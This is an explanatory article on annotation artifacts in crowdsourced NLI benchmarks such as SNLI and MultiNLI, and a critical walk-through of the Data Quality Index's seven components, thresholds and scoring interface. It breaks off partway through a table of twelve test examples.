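# Dataset quality indices for crowdsourced benchmark examples: what they measure and where they mislead

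## Annotation artifacts and the idea of scoring single examples

A benchmark is a collection of questions with recorded answers that researchers use to train and compare language models. Each example in it consists of an input and its recorded answer, called the label. Researchers often pay crowdworkers, who take on small tasks through an online marketplace, to write thousands of examples, and people who write fast fall into habits. If a habit tends to occur with one label, a model can learn the habit and score well without doing the task. Data quality indices are automatic scores meant to catch this, ideally while the writer can still change the example. The best known is the Data Quality Index, which Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues proposed in *DQI* (2020).

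Much of this work grew out of one task, natural language inference (NLI). A system reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." Three hypotheses for it, one per label, are:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
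- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed their crowdworkers these exact sentences as a sample of what to write. Their Stanford NLI dataset, SNLI, takes nearly all its premises from Flickr30k, a collection of photo captions that other crowdworkers had written. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three alternative captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. Until then, researchers had mostly relied on hand-labelled challenge sets with fewer than a thousand examples each.

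Captions also reduced ambiguity in the labels. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. Annotators can usually assume that two captions for one photo describe the same subject. However, the design also left all the wording to people who repeated the same small task many times.

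### What the writers left behind

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave the result its name in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. An annotation artifact is a pattern, left by the way people wrote the examples, that makes the label predictable without the intended reasoning.

The quickest way to write an entailed hypothesis, which must be true, is to say less than the caption does, so writers replace "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For a neutral hypothesis, they add a detail that the caption neither supports nor rules out, such as an adjective like "tall" or "sad", or a reason for what somebody is doing. For contradictions, they often use "nobody", "no" and "never", or stock scenes such as a person sleeping, who cannot be doing whatever the caption describes. Cats are also common in contradictions,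 probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

In SNLI, even the length of a hypothesis is a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues also found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words already in the premise, against 0.2% of the others, which suggests that some workers wrote them by deleting words from the premise.

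The instructions may be partly responsible. The sample answers above use "animals" and "outdoors", leave out the number of dogs, and create the neutral sentence by adding a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the sample likely primed the workers. They did not rerun the collection with a different sample, so this remains a plausible guess.

To measure how much the habits reveal about the label, they trained a simple classifier on counts of the words and word pairs in the hypothesis alone. This is a partial-input baseline, a model that tests whether the label can be guessed from part of an example. It is compared with the majority-class baseline, which always predicts the most common label. SNLI has three labels in nearly equal numbers, so the majority-class baseline reaches only 34.3% accuracy on the test set. The hypothesis-only classifier reached 67.0%. On MultiNLI,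 a later dataset that crowdworkers wrote in the same way for premises from several genres, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against majority-class baselines of about 35%.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test independently, with a neural sentence encoder instead of word counts, and got 69.00% on SNLI against 34.28%. They also looked for individual give-away words by computing, for each word, the share of its occurrences that fall under each label:

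p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

"Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses examined, always in examples labeled contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in examples with that label. These classifiers are primitive by current standards, which if anything strengthens the finding, because even simple models could detect the clues.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten NLI datasets, and their hypothesis-only model beat the majority-class baseline on six. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote on request. But a gain over the baseline is not always evidence of an artifact. On one dataset generated from linguistic annotations, the model scored 86.57% against the baseline's 65.44%, partly because many hypotheses stated that something "was sentient". A model can label these correctly without the premise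 if it has learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. That is background knowledge, which seems different from a flaw in how the hypotheses were written.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into Easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and Hard examples, which it had not. The best of three NLI models that also saw the premise scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. That seems right, but other factors may contribute to the gap, since examples that lack the usual clues may also require subtler inferences or have wrong labels.

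### Four properties under one name

The word "quality" conflates at least four properties: freedom from artifacts, difficulty, label validity, and coverage. Difficulty is how likely a given model, or group of models, is to get the example wrong. Label validity is whether the recorded label is the right answer. Coverage is whether the dataset as a whole contains the range of inferences that the task calls for.

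How difficult an example is for models does not show whether its label is correct, as an invented case illustrates. Suppose the premise is "A man in a red helmet is climbing a rock face", the hypothesis is "The man is using a rope", and the writer recorded entailment. The hypothesis contains no obvious clue to the label. A model that reads carefully will answer neutral, since the caption mentions no rope and some people climb without one, and its answer will be marked wrong. The example is difficult by any measure based on model errors, but its label is wrong. If the hypothesis were instead "Nobody is climbing" and the label contradiction, the label would be clearly correct, and a model familiar with SNLI could predict it from the first word alone.

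Wrong and disputable labels are common enough to matter. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of 56,951 pairs. The final label was the one chosen by at least three of the five people, counting the original writer. All five agreed on 58.3% of pairs. The writer's label failed to win a majority on 8.8%, with the majority choosing a different label on 6.8% and no label winning three votes on 2.0%. Agreement was weakest for neutral, the label at issue in the rope example. The check covered the whole test and development sets but only about a tenth of the corpus, so most training pairs have only the label their writer gave them.

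Gururangan and colleagues caution that deleting examples with artifacts can reduce a dataset's coverage and create new artifacts. For example, a model should learn to infer "animal" from "dog", but deleting the easy entailments that use this inference removes the examples that teach it. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly under the other two labels, so it is again a clue to the label.

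More basically, they argue that an artifact is a flaw in the dataset's distribution and does not make any particular example incorrect. "Nobody is climbing" is a valid contradiction, and it would be harmless in a dataset where "nobody" appeared equally often under all three labels. This complicates scoring examples one at a time, because the same sentence deserves a different score depending on what else is in the dataset.

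Mishra and colleagues define higher quality as "lower bias and higher generalization capability". They use "bias" to mean artifacts and similar accidental correlations, and "generalization" to mean how well a model trained on the data does on data collected in some other way. Their paper explicitly excludes flaws in the recorded labels. *A Survey of Parameters Associated with the Quality of Benchmarks in NLP*, a later paper by the same group (Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2022), draws 68 candidate warning signs from 77 papers. It lists those that concern recorded labels under "miscellaneous", outside the seven text properties meant to form the index. A high score is therefore no evidence that the answer is right, and the rope example could receive one.

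### The remedies available by 2020

The DQI proposal sorts existing remedies into four types. One is pruning a finished dataset with an algorithm such as AFLite, which removes examples that simple classifiers predict too easily.

A second family leaves the data alone and changes the training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately naive model that uses only a known bias, for instance which words the premise and hypothesis share. They then train the main model in tandem with it. In the simplest version the pair's joint prediction for each label is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities:

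p_joint(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_bias(label)

Training rewards the joint prediction of the naive model and the main model. When the naive model already gets an example right, learning the same shortcut would improve the joint prediction very little, so training pushes the main model toward other patterns. Only the main model is used at test time. Clark and colleagues report gains of 12 points on a visual question answering test with shifted answer frequencies and 9 points on an adversarial reading test, though they chose the settings of one variant using the test data. The method requires that someone has already identified the bias.

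In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write adversarial examples. Each writer received a passage and a target label and tried to write a hypothesis that a trained model would misclassify. Writers kept trying until they fooled the model or ran out of attempts, with a limit of five in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties, so the procedure tested label validity as well as difficulty. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model and repeated the process. The average number of attempts rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the second.

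The last family is counterfactual editing, in which a writer changes an existing example just enough to flip its correct label. The two versions share most of their words, so those words can't predict which label each version has. Mishra and colleagues object that this method relies heavily on the dataset's makers to list in advance the phenomena worth editing.

### The case for a graded score

Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2020), in a workshop paper also titled *DQI*, argue that the existing methods make only binary decisions. An algorithm keeps or removes an example, or a model is fooled or not. The person who wrote the example never learns what was wrong with it and will probably repeat the mistake. The money spent on discarded examples is also wasted, and several of the methods have to train a model at every iteration.

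This description somewhat exaggerates the state of the field in 2020. Training a model to avoid relying on a known bias doesn't involve accepting or rejecting examples, and Clark and colleagues recommend it partly because it lets people keep using datasets they have already paid for. The writers for Adversarial NLI received graded feedback, since they saw the probability the model gave to every label after each attempt. In *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation*, Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues (2023) also acknowledge a 2019 interface for writing quiz questions that highlighted the words that mattered most to a model's prediction.

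A label probability shows a writer how close the model came to choosing the wrong label, and highlighted words show what the model relied on. Neither explains what is wrong with the example as an addition to the dataset, for instance that its opening word already appears hundreds of times in examples labeled contradiction. Both also depend on a particular model. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that questions written to defeat the weaker systems behind the quiz interface may not be difficult for a stronger one.

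Gururangan and colleagues had already suggested, in 2018, building in systems that flag examples which seem to use over-represented habits. The Arizona State proposal goes further. In its strongest form, it calls for a score with four features:

- It is graded, so a writer can see whether a revision helped and by how much.
- It breaks down into named parts, so a low value points to a cause such as length, repeated phrasing or overlap with the premise.
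- It arrives while the example is still a draft, when a fix costs one more sentence instead of a discarded example.
- It comes from statistics of the text, with no model to train on the dataset, so it is cheap and does not lose its meaning when a better model appears.

The last two are at least technically feasible. Arunkumar and colleagues report that computing the effect of one new example takes a couple of seconds on an ordinary processor.

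Mishra and colleagues take their inspiration from indices of water and air quality. Acceptable limits for water depend on its use, since water fit for irrigation may be unfit to drink, and they likewise expect the limits for biomedical text to differ from those for general text. Their set-up also treats artifacts as properties of collections. When a writer proposes a new example for a dataset that already holds n examples, the index estimates how adding it would affect the whole dataset.

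## The seven components of the Data Quality Index

The index consists of seven numbers, each measuring a different property of a dataset's text. In their first paper, Mishra and colleagues say they chose the seven properties "purely based on our intuition". They included vocabulary, for example, because it distinguishes natural languages from machine languages. They reasoned that a dataset with few different words leaves more room for misunderstanding, and therefore for artifacts.

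After choosing the seven properties, the index's developers searched the literature for what they call leads and sorted these under the seven headings, with an eighth group for the rest. The survey therefore informed the formulas but not the choice of categories. A lead could be a direct sign of artifacts, a way to detect them by probing a model, or a way to remove them. Many leads came from papers that never mention artifacts. For example, if a paper found that models struggle with multistep reasoning, the developers listed multistep reasoning as a lead, on the theory that a model that fails at it may be relying on shortcuts.

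Some leads needed several steps of inference. For example, hypothesis-only models do worse on MultiNLI than on SNLI, and earlier papers attributed this to MultiNLI's several genres. From this, Mishra and colleagues concluded that a large vocabulary is desirable. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on comparing two datasets that differ in many other ways.

They then dropped the leads that depended on the weaknesses of particular models, since somebody would have to revise those whenever a better model appeared. This removed half of the leads under the seven headings. (An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words.)

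| Component | Leads kept | Leads left out |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 3, e.g. vocabulary size relative to dataset size | 2, e.g. adverbs such as "always" and "never" |
| N-gram frequency across examples | 4, e.g. stereotypes | 6, e.g. figures of speech |
| Sentence similarity across examples | 2, sentence structure and length variation | 4, e.g. repeated opening words |
| Word similarity within an example | none | 3, e.g. working out what a pronoun refers to |
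| Premise-hypothesis similarity | 2, word overlap and sentence similarity | none |
| N-gram frequency per label | 16, e.g. negation | 13, e.g. replacing a word with a more general one |
| Train-test similarity | 2, e.g. the habits of individual annotators | 1, unrepresentative negative examples |

Some of these decisions are hard to understand. The index has no term for repeated opening words, although they are a property of the text, not of any particular model. It also has no term for replacing "dog" with "animal", one of the best documented habits of SNLI's writers. It can still pick up both indirectly, by counting words. The lead about annotators' habits was kept, even though none of the seven formulas uses information about who wrote an example.

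Word similarity within an example has no surviving lead. Mishra and colleagues kept the component anyway, because they wanted at least one term for every property and used the leads to extend their intuition without relying on them completely. In the later survey, they concede that the feasibility of such a metric "is unknown". They also see a use for the dropped leads in a version of the index built for one model, which could, for instance, require a minimum number of figures of speech so that the dataset contains enough material that is hard for that model.

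### Vocabulary

In the formulas below, X is the dataset, size(X) is its number of examples, and S is the collection of all its sentences, two per NLI example. σ is the standard deviation, and sgn is the sign function, which gives 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. In every formula, a higher value is meant to be better.

The vocabulary component is:

C1 = v(X) / size(X) + σ(s) × [Σ sgn((s − a)(b − s)) / size(S)]

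Here v(X) is the number of different words in the dataset and s is the length of a sentence in words. The sum runs over all sentences. The limits a and b are the shortest and longest acceptable lengths, which somebody has to set by hand. A sentence between the limits adds 1 to the sum and a sentence outside them subtracts 1, so the expression in square brackets is 1 if every sentence is acceptable and 0 if only half are.

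This component is based on the idea that a small vocabulary leads to repetition and that a model can overfit to sentences of one typical length. Extreme lengths are also undesirable because short hypotheses tend to be labeled entailment and long ones neutral.

The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and its three hypotheses from the SNLI instructions make a convenient toy dataset. It has three examples and, counting the premise once per example, six sentences, with lengths of 7, 4, 7, 8, 7 and 7 words. There are 20 different words. With limits of a = 3 and b = 20, every sentence is acceptable, and C1 is 20/3 + 1.25 × 1 = 7.91. Now suppose a writer adds a fourth example with the same premise and one of two contradictions:

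| Dataset | v(X) / size(X) | σ(s) | Length limits | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three original examples | 20/3 = 6.67 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 7.91 |
| With "Nobody runs" added | 22/4 = 5.50 | 1.90 | 0.75 | 6.92 |
| With "The animals are asleep indoors beside a warm fireplace" added | 25/4 = 6.25 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 7.57 |

"Nobody runs" does worse, as it should, but only because of the vocabulary ratio. The length part of the formula rises from 1.25 to 1.42 (1.90 × 0.75) even though the sentence is too short for the limits, because one extreme sentence adds more to the spread than the limits take away.

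The fireplace sentence also lowers the component, even though it adds five new words, because the first three examples averaged almost seven new words each. As a dataset grows, most common words have already appeared, so this ratio tends to fall whatever the writers do. Small datasets therefore have an advantage over large ones for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

If more than half of the sentences fall outside the length limits, the expression in square brackets is negative, and a larger spread in length lowers C1 instead of raising it. In the workshop paper, Mishra and colleagues report a value just below zero for SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, so length variation had little effect on C1 there.

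### N-gram frequency across examples

The component for repeated words and phrases looks at eight levels of text: all words, verbs, adjectives, nouns, adverbs, bigrams (two consecutive words), trigrams (three) and whole sentences. It adds up one product per level:

C2 = Σ over levels i of [1 / σ(ν / size(i))] × [Σ (ν − c)(d − ν) / size(i)]

The symbol ν is the number of times a word or phrase occurs, and size(i) is the number of units at that level. The limits c and d are the lowest and highest acceptable frequencies, which again must be set by hand, separately for each level.

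The left-hand factor is large when all words at a level occur about equally often. According to Mishra and colleagues, very uneven frequencies could lead a model to ignore or misinterpret rare words and to memorize accidental associations with common ones. In all natural text, words like "a" and "the" occur constantly and most others rarely, so the factor can only compare one uneven dataset with another.

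The right-hand factor checks that frequencies stay between the limits. The upper limit is needed because a model can exploit a phrase that occurs hundreds of times. The lower limit is needed because a model can't learn anything without some regularity. If every word in a training set occurred only once, nothing the model learned from one example would help it with the next. A dataset of random strings would contain no artifacts, but no model could learn a task from it.

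The authors call useful regularity inductive bias and harmful regularity spurious bias, and several components aim for an intermediate value. Arunkumar and colleagues built this into their interface, which colors values green near an ideal point, then yellow and then red as they move away from it in either direction. The principle seems right, but nobody has an independent way to find the ideal point, and the same frequency could be useful for one word and harmful for another. For example, it is useful regularity when "dog" appears under all three labels, but not when "nobody" appears under only one.

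The printed formula also seems to be missing the sign function, although Mishra and colleagues say they define c and d in the same way as the length limits in the vocabulary component. Without it, the formula would produce very large numbers. With limits of 2 and 100, a word that occurs 50 times would contribute 48 × 50 = 2,400. But the values that Mishra and colleagues report for this factor on four datasets all lie between about −0.002 and 1, and several are exactly 1, which is what the sign function gives when every word is within the limits. They very likely used the sign function in the calculation and left it out of the printed formula.

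More seriously, the eight levels have very different scales, and the formula has no weights to correct for this. Trigrams rarely repeat, so their frequencies have a tiny spread, and the inverse of that spread is large. In the part of SNLI that AFLite keeps, trigrams supply about 85% of the component, while single words, where researchers first found artifacts such as "nobody", supply about 1%.

### Sentence similarity across examples

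Like the fifth and seventh components, this one uses semantic textual similarity (STS), a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Mishra and colleagues do not specify which model should compute it, and they mention paraphrase detection and duplicate detection as alternatives. The index therefore depends on the model used, and a new similarity model could change a dataset's scores even if the dataset stays the same.

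The printed formula uses nested absolute values, but it is equivalent to this:

C3 = size(S) / (σ(n) + 1) + 2 × size(S) / (2 × shortfall + 1)

For each sentence, n is the number of other sentences whose similarity to it is below a threshold, SIM. The shortfall is the sum of how far each sentence's e most similar sentences fall below SIM in similarity, with those at or above SIM counted as zero. Both SIM and e are set by hand. The authors tried values of e such as 0.25 and 0.5, presumably as shares of the dataset.

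The left-hand part of C3 is high when all sentences are about equally isolated, and the right-hand part is high when each sentence has enough close neighbors. A sentence with no similar sentences may give the model too little to learn from. The authors think a dataset where some sentences are much more isolated than others could also produce artifacts.

However, the formula has no upper limit on similarity. If a dataset repeats one sentence a thousand times, n is 0 throughout, its spread is 0, and there is no shortfall, so the component takes its highest possible value, 3 × size(S). Arunkumar and colleagues say that this component should also show whether an example is too similar to existing ones, and their display lets a reviewer look for that. But the formula can't detect it, so any protection against near-duplicates has to come from the other components.

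### Word similarity within an example

This component compares the words inside each sentence with one another:

C4 = size(S) / (Σ |w − WSIM| + 1)

For each word, w is the sum of the word's similarities to the other words in its sentence, divided by the sentence's length. The sum in the denominator runs over every word of every sentence. WSIM is a threshold set by hand, and Mishra and colleagues used 0.5 for SNLI.

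They describe WSIM as a minimum, but the absolute value makes it a target, because a word too similar to its neighbors counts as much against the dataset as one too different. They take a low average similarity to mean that the text is noisy, and a high one to mean that its words are too closely tied to one another.

This component is the only one with no lead behind it, and its connection to artifacts is the least clear. The sentence "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" has several related words because guitars and stages belong together, but that doesn't reveal a label. The component may be more useful in the interface that Arunkumar and colleagues built, where it also compares words across the premise and the hypothesis and can show that a hypothesis repeats the premise's words, though the next component already covers such repetition.

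### Similarity between premise and hypothesis

The fifth component is the sum of six terms, which cover how closely the two halves of an example match. Let p be the premise, h the hypothesis, Sim(p, h) their similarity, and s_p and s_h their lengths. The terms, as Mishra and colleagues define them, are:

- Target similarity: size(X) / (Σ |Sim(p, h) − ISIM| + 1). This is high when similarities are close to a hand-set value, ISIM. A very similar pair suggests entailment and a very dissimilar one suggests neutral.
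- Matching length: size(X) / (Σ |s_p − s_h| + 1). This is high when hypotheses are about as long as their premises, so that a model can't use the difference as a clue.
- Spread of length gaps: σ(|s_p − s_h|) / size(X). This is high when the gap varies, so that a model does not come to expect a particular gap.
- Spread of similarity: σ(Sim(p, h)) / size(X). The reasoning is the same, applied to similarity.
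- Low word overlap: the combined length of the premise and hypothesis divided by the number of words they share, averaged over all examples.
- Low word similarity: 1 / Σ m, averaged over all examples, where m is the similarity of a hypothesis word to the closest word in the premise.

The overlap term defined above follows the authors' explanation, but their formula is different. It replaces the number of shared words with the sum of sgn(2 − ν) over the distinct words in the example, where ν is how often each word occurs there. A word that occurs once adds 1, a word that occurs twice adds 0, and a word that occurs more often subtracts 1. This sum counts the words that the two sentences do not share, so the printed term rises with overlap instead of falling.

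In the dogs example, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" shares only "running" with the premise, apart from function words such as "are" and "a". The two sentences have 15 words in total, so the term should be 15/1 = 15. "Dogs are running through a field", almost a copy of the premise, shares three content words, so the term should be 13/3 = 4.3, which is lower, as intended. The printed formula instead gives 15/9 = 1.7 for the puppies and 13/1 = 13 for the near-copy. The value reported for SNLI, about 20, fits the explanation much better than the formula. Even the intended version fails when an example has no shared words, because it divides by zero.

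The two spread terms each divide a standard deviation by the number of examples to account for differences in dataset size. But a standard deviation doesn't grow with the number of examples, so the division only makes both terms shrink toward zero as the dataset grows. On the part of SNLI that AFLite keeps, each term is below 0.004. The component totals 24.6, and more than four fifths of that comes from the overlap term.

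### N-gram frequency per label

The sixth component is the only one that uses the labels, so it comes closest to the definition of an annotation artifact. It is also the longest. For each label, it adds up three things:

- At each of the eight levels of text, the product [1 / σ(ν / size(i))] × [Σ (g − ν) / size(i)], counting only examples with that label.
- The matching-length term from the fifth component, for that label only.
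- The term for the spread of length gaps, also for that label only.

The threshold g is the highest acceptable frequency of a word or phrase within one label, and someone has to set it by hand for each level. As in the second component, Mishra and colleagues print this part without the sign function, although their reported values never exceed 1.

The component then adds a term that compares the labels with one another:

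Σ over levels i of size(i) / (Σ σ(k) + 1)

Here k stands for three numbers per word or phrase, one for each label. Each is the number of times the word occurs under that label, minus one, or zero if it doesn't occur. If a word is spread evenly across the labels, the three numbers are close together and σ(k) is small. "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always under contradiction, so its numbers are 0, 0 and 51, and its σ(k) is 24.

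This measures something relevant, but it uses raw counts where shares would be more informative. An invented word that occurs 2,000 times under one label and 1,600 times under each of the other two would have a σ(k) of 189, almost eight times that of "nobody". Yet a model that sees this word can guess the label correctly only 38% of the time, against 100% for "nobody". A common word with a slight imbalance can therefore lower the score more than a rare word that fully determines the label. The p(label | word) that Poliak and colleagues used would rank the two words in the opposite order.

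Because the formula computes the length terms separately for each label and then adds them, it can also give a higher score when length reveals the label, which is the artifact the matching-length term should discourage. Suppose hypotheses are on average five words shorter than their premises under one label and nine words shorter under another. The matching-length terms for the two labels add up to about 1/5 + 1/9 = 0.31. If the gap were seven words under both labels, they would add up to about 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. The average gap is the same in both cases, but the score is higher when the gap differs by label.

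Mishra and colleagues also describe these length terms inconsistently. The overview in their workshop paper lists larger length gaps within a label as good for quality and greater variation in those gaps as bad, but the formula and the explanation in the first paper give the opposite directions. The two entries in the overview were probably swapped by mistake, because it gives the expected directions for the same quantities in the fifth component.

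### Similarity between training and test sets

The last component concerns how the dataset's makers divide it into a training set and a test set:

C7 = size(X_test) / (Σ |M − SSIM| + 1)

M is each test example's similarity to the most similar training example, and SSIM is a hand-set target. A model can answer a test example from memory if it is nearly identical to a training example, while Mishra and colleagues consider an example unnecessarily hard if it resembles nothing in the training set. The second claim is debatable, because researchers often want to know how a model handles unfamiliar material. It makes more sense for an ordinary test set than for an out-of-distribution test, which is meant to differ from the training data.

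The component doesn't measure either of the problems raised by the two leads behind it. The first is that results from a single fixed split into training and test sets can be misleading, and the second is that models do worse on examples by annotators whose work they have not seen in training. The authors address both in their interface, where a user can redraw the split at random while keeping all examples by the same annotator, or with the same premise, on the same side.

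Here too, the reported values are inconsistent with the printed formulas. On SNLI, this component (C7) and the one for word similarity within an example (C4) are both below 0.01. Because similarities normally lie between −1 and 1, C7 as printed could never fall below about 0.7 with the paper's targets. For ten-word sentences, C4 could not fall below about 0.06. The actual calculations must have been different, perhaps in how the result was scaled. This doesn't make the underlying ideas wrong, but anyone who implements the formulas as printed should expect different numbers.

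### Thresholds set by hand

The formulas contain ten named thresholds: a, b, c, d, SIM, e, WSIM, ISIM, g and SSIM. The frequency limits c, d and g each need a separate value for each of the eight levels of text, so there are 31 values to set in total.

To compare four datasets, Mishra and colleagues tuned the thresholds by hand on 0.01% of the data, or about 55 examples for SNLI. They liken this to the way people learn from a few examples. It is hard to see how 55 examples could determine 31 threshold values, so much of the tuning must have relied on judgment.

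Raising the threshold ISIM from 0.3 to 0.6 increased the target-similarity term on the same SNLI examples from 2.2 to 6.3, a far larger change than any difference found on that term between the examples AFLite keeps and those it removes. Scores are comparable only if the thresholds are the same, and even then the ranking of two datasets could depend on which thresholds are used.

### Where the formulas pull against each other

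Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the components depend on one another and that a user has to optimize across them. But in several cases, improving one term makes another worse.

The components conflict most clearly over sentence length. The vocabulary component rises when sentence lengths vary, while the fifth component falls when a hypothesis and its premise differ in length. A dataset could score well on both by pairing short premises with short hypotheses and long ones with long ones, but SNLI's writers receive the premise and control only the hypothesis. Their easiest way to increase variation is to write a hypothesis much shorter or longer than the premise. In the toy dataset, adding "Nobody runs" increases the length part of the vocabulary component from 1.25 to 1.42 and reduces the matching-length term from 0.6 to 0.4.

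The fifth component also rewards both closeness to a target and variety, which conflict. If every hypothesis were exactly as long as its premise, the matching-length term would be at its maximum, but the length gaps would have no spread. Likewise, if every pair had exactly the target similarity, similarity would have no spread. The formulas count every departure from the target as a fault, then add back a small amount for variety that depends on the size of the dataset. This differs from rewarding a good average with some variety around it, which would be sensible.

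A third conflict concerns hypothesis length. The low-word-similarity term sums a value for each hypothesis word and takes the reciprocal, so a longer hypothesis usually gets a lower score. The matching-length term improves as the hypothesis gets closer in length to its premise. For SNLI, the reported value of that term implies an average gap of about seven words, usually because the hypothesis is shorter. Writing longer hypotheses would therefore improve the matching-length term but worsen the low-word-similarity term.

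New words are also a problem. Each one raises the vocabulary component, which has no upper limit, but a word that occurs only once may fall below the minimum frequency c and lower the second component. Arunkumar and colleagues seem to have noticed this. They describe sentences that add extremely many new words as undesirable because such sentences give a model too little regularity to learn from. They also point out that new words don't help if only a few examples supply them all, because the other examples then become easy. The vocabulary formula doesn't account for either problem.

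The third component is high when each sentence has close neighbors in the dataset, while the seventh is high when the closest training example is only moderately similar to each test example. The DQI paper tests values of SIM up to 0.7 but values of SSIM only up to 0.4. If most sentences have neighbors with similarity above 0.7 and the training/test split is random, many test examples will have a training example with similarity well above 0.4.

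### From seven numbers to one

The paper reports 20 sub-components and 133 terms in the index for NLI. The formulas clearly show the 20 sub-components: three in the vocabulary component, two each in the second and third, one in the fourth, six in the fifth, five in the sixth and one in the seventh. It is harder to see how the paper reaches 133 terms, since counting each level of text and each label separately wherever the formulas do so gives 91.

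*A Proposal to Study "Is High Quality Data All We Need?"* (Mishra and Arunkumar, 2022) partly explains the figure of 133. It says that ignoring the labels removes 80 terms from the sixth component and leaves 40, which implies 120 in total. That is five sub-components times eight levels times three labels, although two of the five concern sentence length and have no levels. Adding the 13 sub-components outside the second and sixth components gives 133, but this leaves no terms for the second.

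However many terms there are, the authors never specified how to combine them into one score. They write only that

DQI = f(C1, C2, C3, C4, C5, C6, C7)

and that f depends on the task and the dataset and needs experimental tuning. There is no proposed form for f, no set of weights and no procedure for the tuning. Strictly speaking, then, the Data Quality Index is a list of seven numbers and a plan to turn them into an index.

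Adding the seven components would not give a useful overall score, because their values on SNLI range from less than 0.001 to 8,668. The second component would make up nearly all of the sum, and it mostly measures how evenly trigrams are distributed.

On other datasets, the sum would be misleading. Mishra and colleagues report a value of 1.5 × 10^17 for the sixth component on the MultiNLI examples that AFLite removes. Nearly all of it comes from sentences labeled neutral or contradiction. Each of these sentences occurs only once under its label, so the standard deviation of their frequencies should be zero and its reciprocal infinite. The reported figure probably comes from a rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. A similar value appears for the Story Cloze Test, a dataset in which a system chooses the right ending for a short story.

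For their interface, Arunkumar and colleagues avoided the problem of scale by converting each component to a percentile, which shows how an example compares with others, and averaging the seven percentiles. This is a reasonable practical solution, but it gives every component the same weight. The similarity of words within a sentence, which no leads supported, therefore counts as much as the association between words and labels, which sixteen leads supported.

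A better way to choose weights would be to find out which components predict something useful. Mishra and Arunkumar planned to prune SNLI with each of the seven components separately, keep the two components that gave the most accurate models, and then test the individual terms of those two on SNLI, MultiNLI and the question answering dataset SQuAD. They expected the two sentence-similarity components, the third and the fifth, to give the most accurate models, because earlier work had often linked word overlap and similarity to artifacts. In their reported preliminary experiments, they had tried only one term, the number of different words per example.

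## How the index scores one example

The seven components describe a whole dataset, but a writer needs an assessment of a single draft. Mishra and colleagues score an example in two ways. The first applies the formulas to the example alone, as if it were a whole dataset. They call this a cold start because it is the only option while a new dataset is still empty. The second calculates a component for the examples already collected, recalculates it with the new example added, and takes the difference.

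The toy dataset about running dogs shows how the routes differ. The premise with "Nobody runs" has a vocabulary score of 9.0 on its own, and the premise with the long sentence about a warm fireplace has 15.0. Adding them to the three original examples changes the dataset's score by −0.99 and −0.34, respectively. Both routes correctly rank the fireplace sentence higher. But both sentences lower the dataset's score on the before-and-after route, so a writer who saw only the direction of the change could not tell that the fireplace sentence is good.

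The cold start is attractive because the formulas can, at least in principle, score the first example anyone writes, whereas AFLite has to train classifiers on a large set of examples before it can score any of them. Comparing values before and after an example is added is closer to the index's purpose, since artifacts are properties of collections. The paper subtracts the new value from the old one, so a positive difference means that the component fell, which counts against the new example.

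### From numbers to colours

Each component appears as a green, yellow or red circle, so writers do not have to interpret these numbers. Mishra and colleagues intend the colours as advice to proceed, revise or stop. The writer sees colours for the difference the new example makes. The reviewer, whom they call the analyst, also sees colours for the dataset with that example added.

VAIDA, the interface that shows these scores to writers as they work, colors each component's score red, yellow or green. Arunkumar and colleagues set the boundaries between colors by hand on 0.01% of SNLI's training data, again about 55 examples, or 18 per label if the labels were evenly mixed. A scale that runs from red through yellow to green and back to red has four boundaries, so the seven components need 28, about one for every two examples. They add that the right boundaries depend on the application and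 on the examples already in the dataset, so in practice somebody would have to repeat the tuning as the dataset grows.

VAIDA averages a draft's seven percentiles into an overall quality figure, then compares it with the figures for existing examples to estimate how likely the reviewer is to accept the draft. This average can hide a serious fault in one component. Suppose a draft beats 70% of existing examples on six components but only 5% on the label component, because its first word gives the answer away. Its average is (6 × 70 + 5) / 7, or about 61, which is still well above 50.

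A draft's percentile also depends on the examples it is compared with, so the same sentence could rank high among hastily written examples and low among carefully written ones.

### Twelve test cases

To show that the index works on single examples, Mishra and colleagues scored twelve SNLI examples from *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020). AFLite had removed six and retained six, with two examples per label in each group. If the index agrees with AFLite, the retained six should score higher.

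| Name | Premise, in brief | Hypothesis | Label | AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treadmill | Woman about to run | "A woman is preparing to sleep on a treadmill." | Contradiction | Removed |
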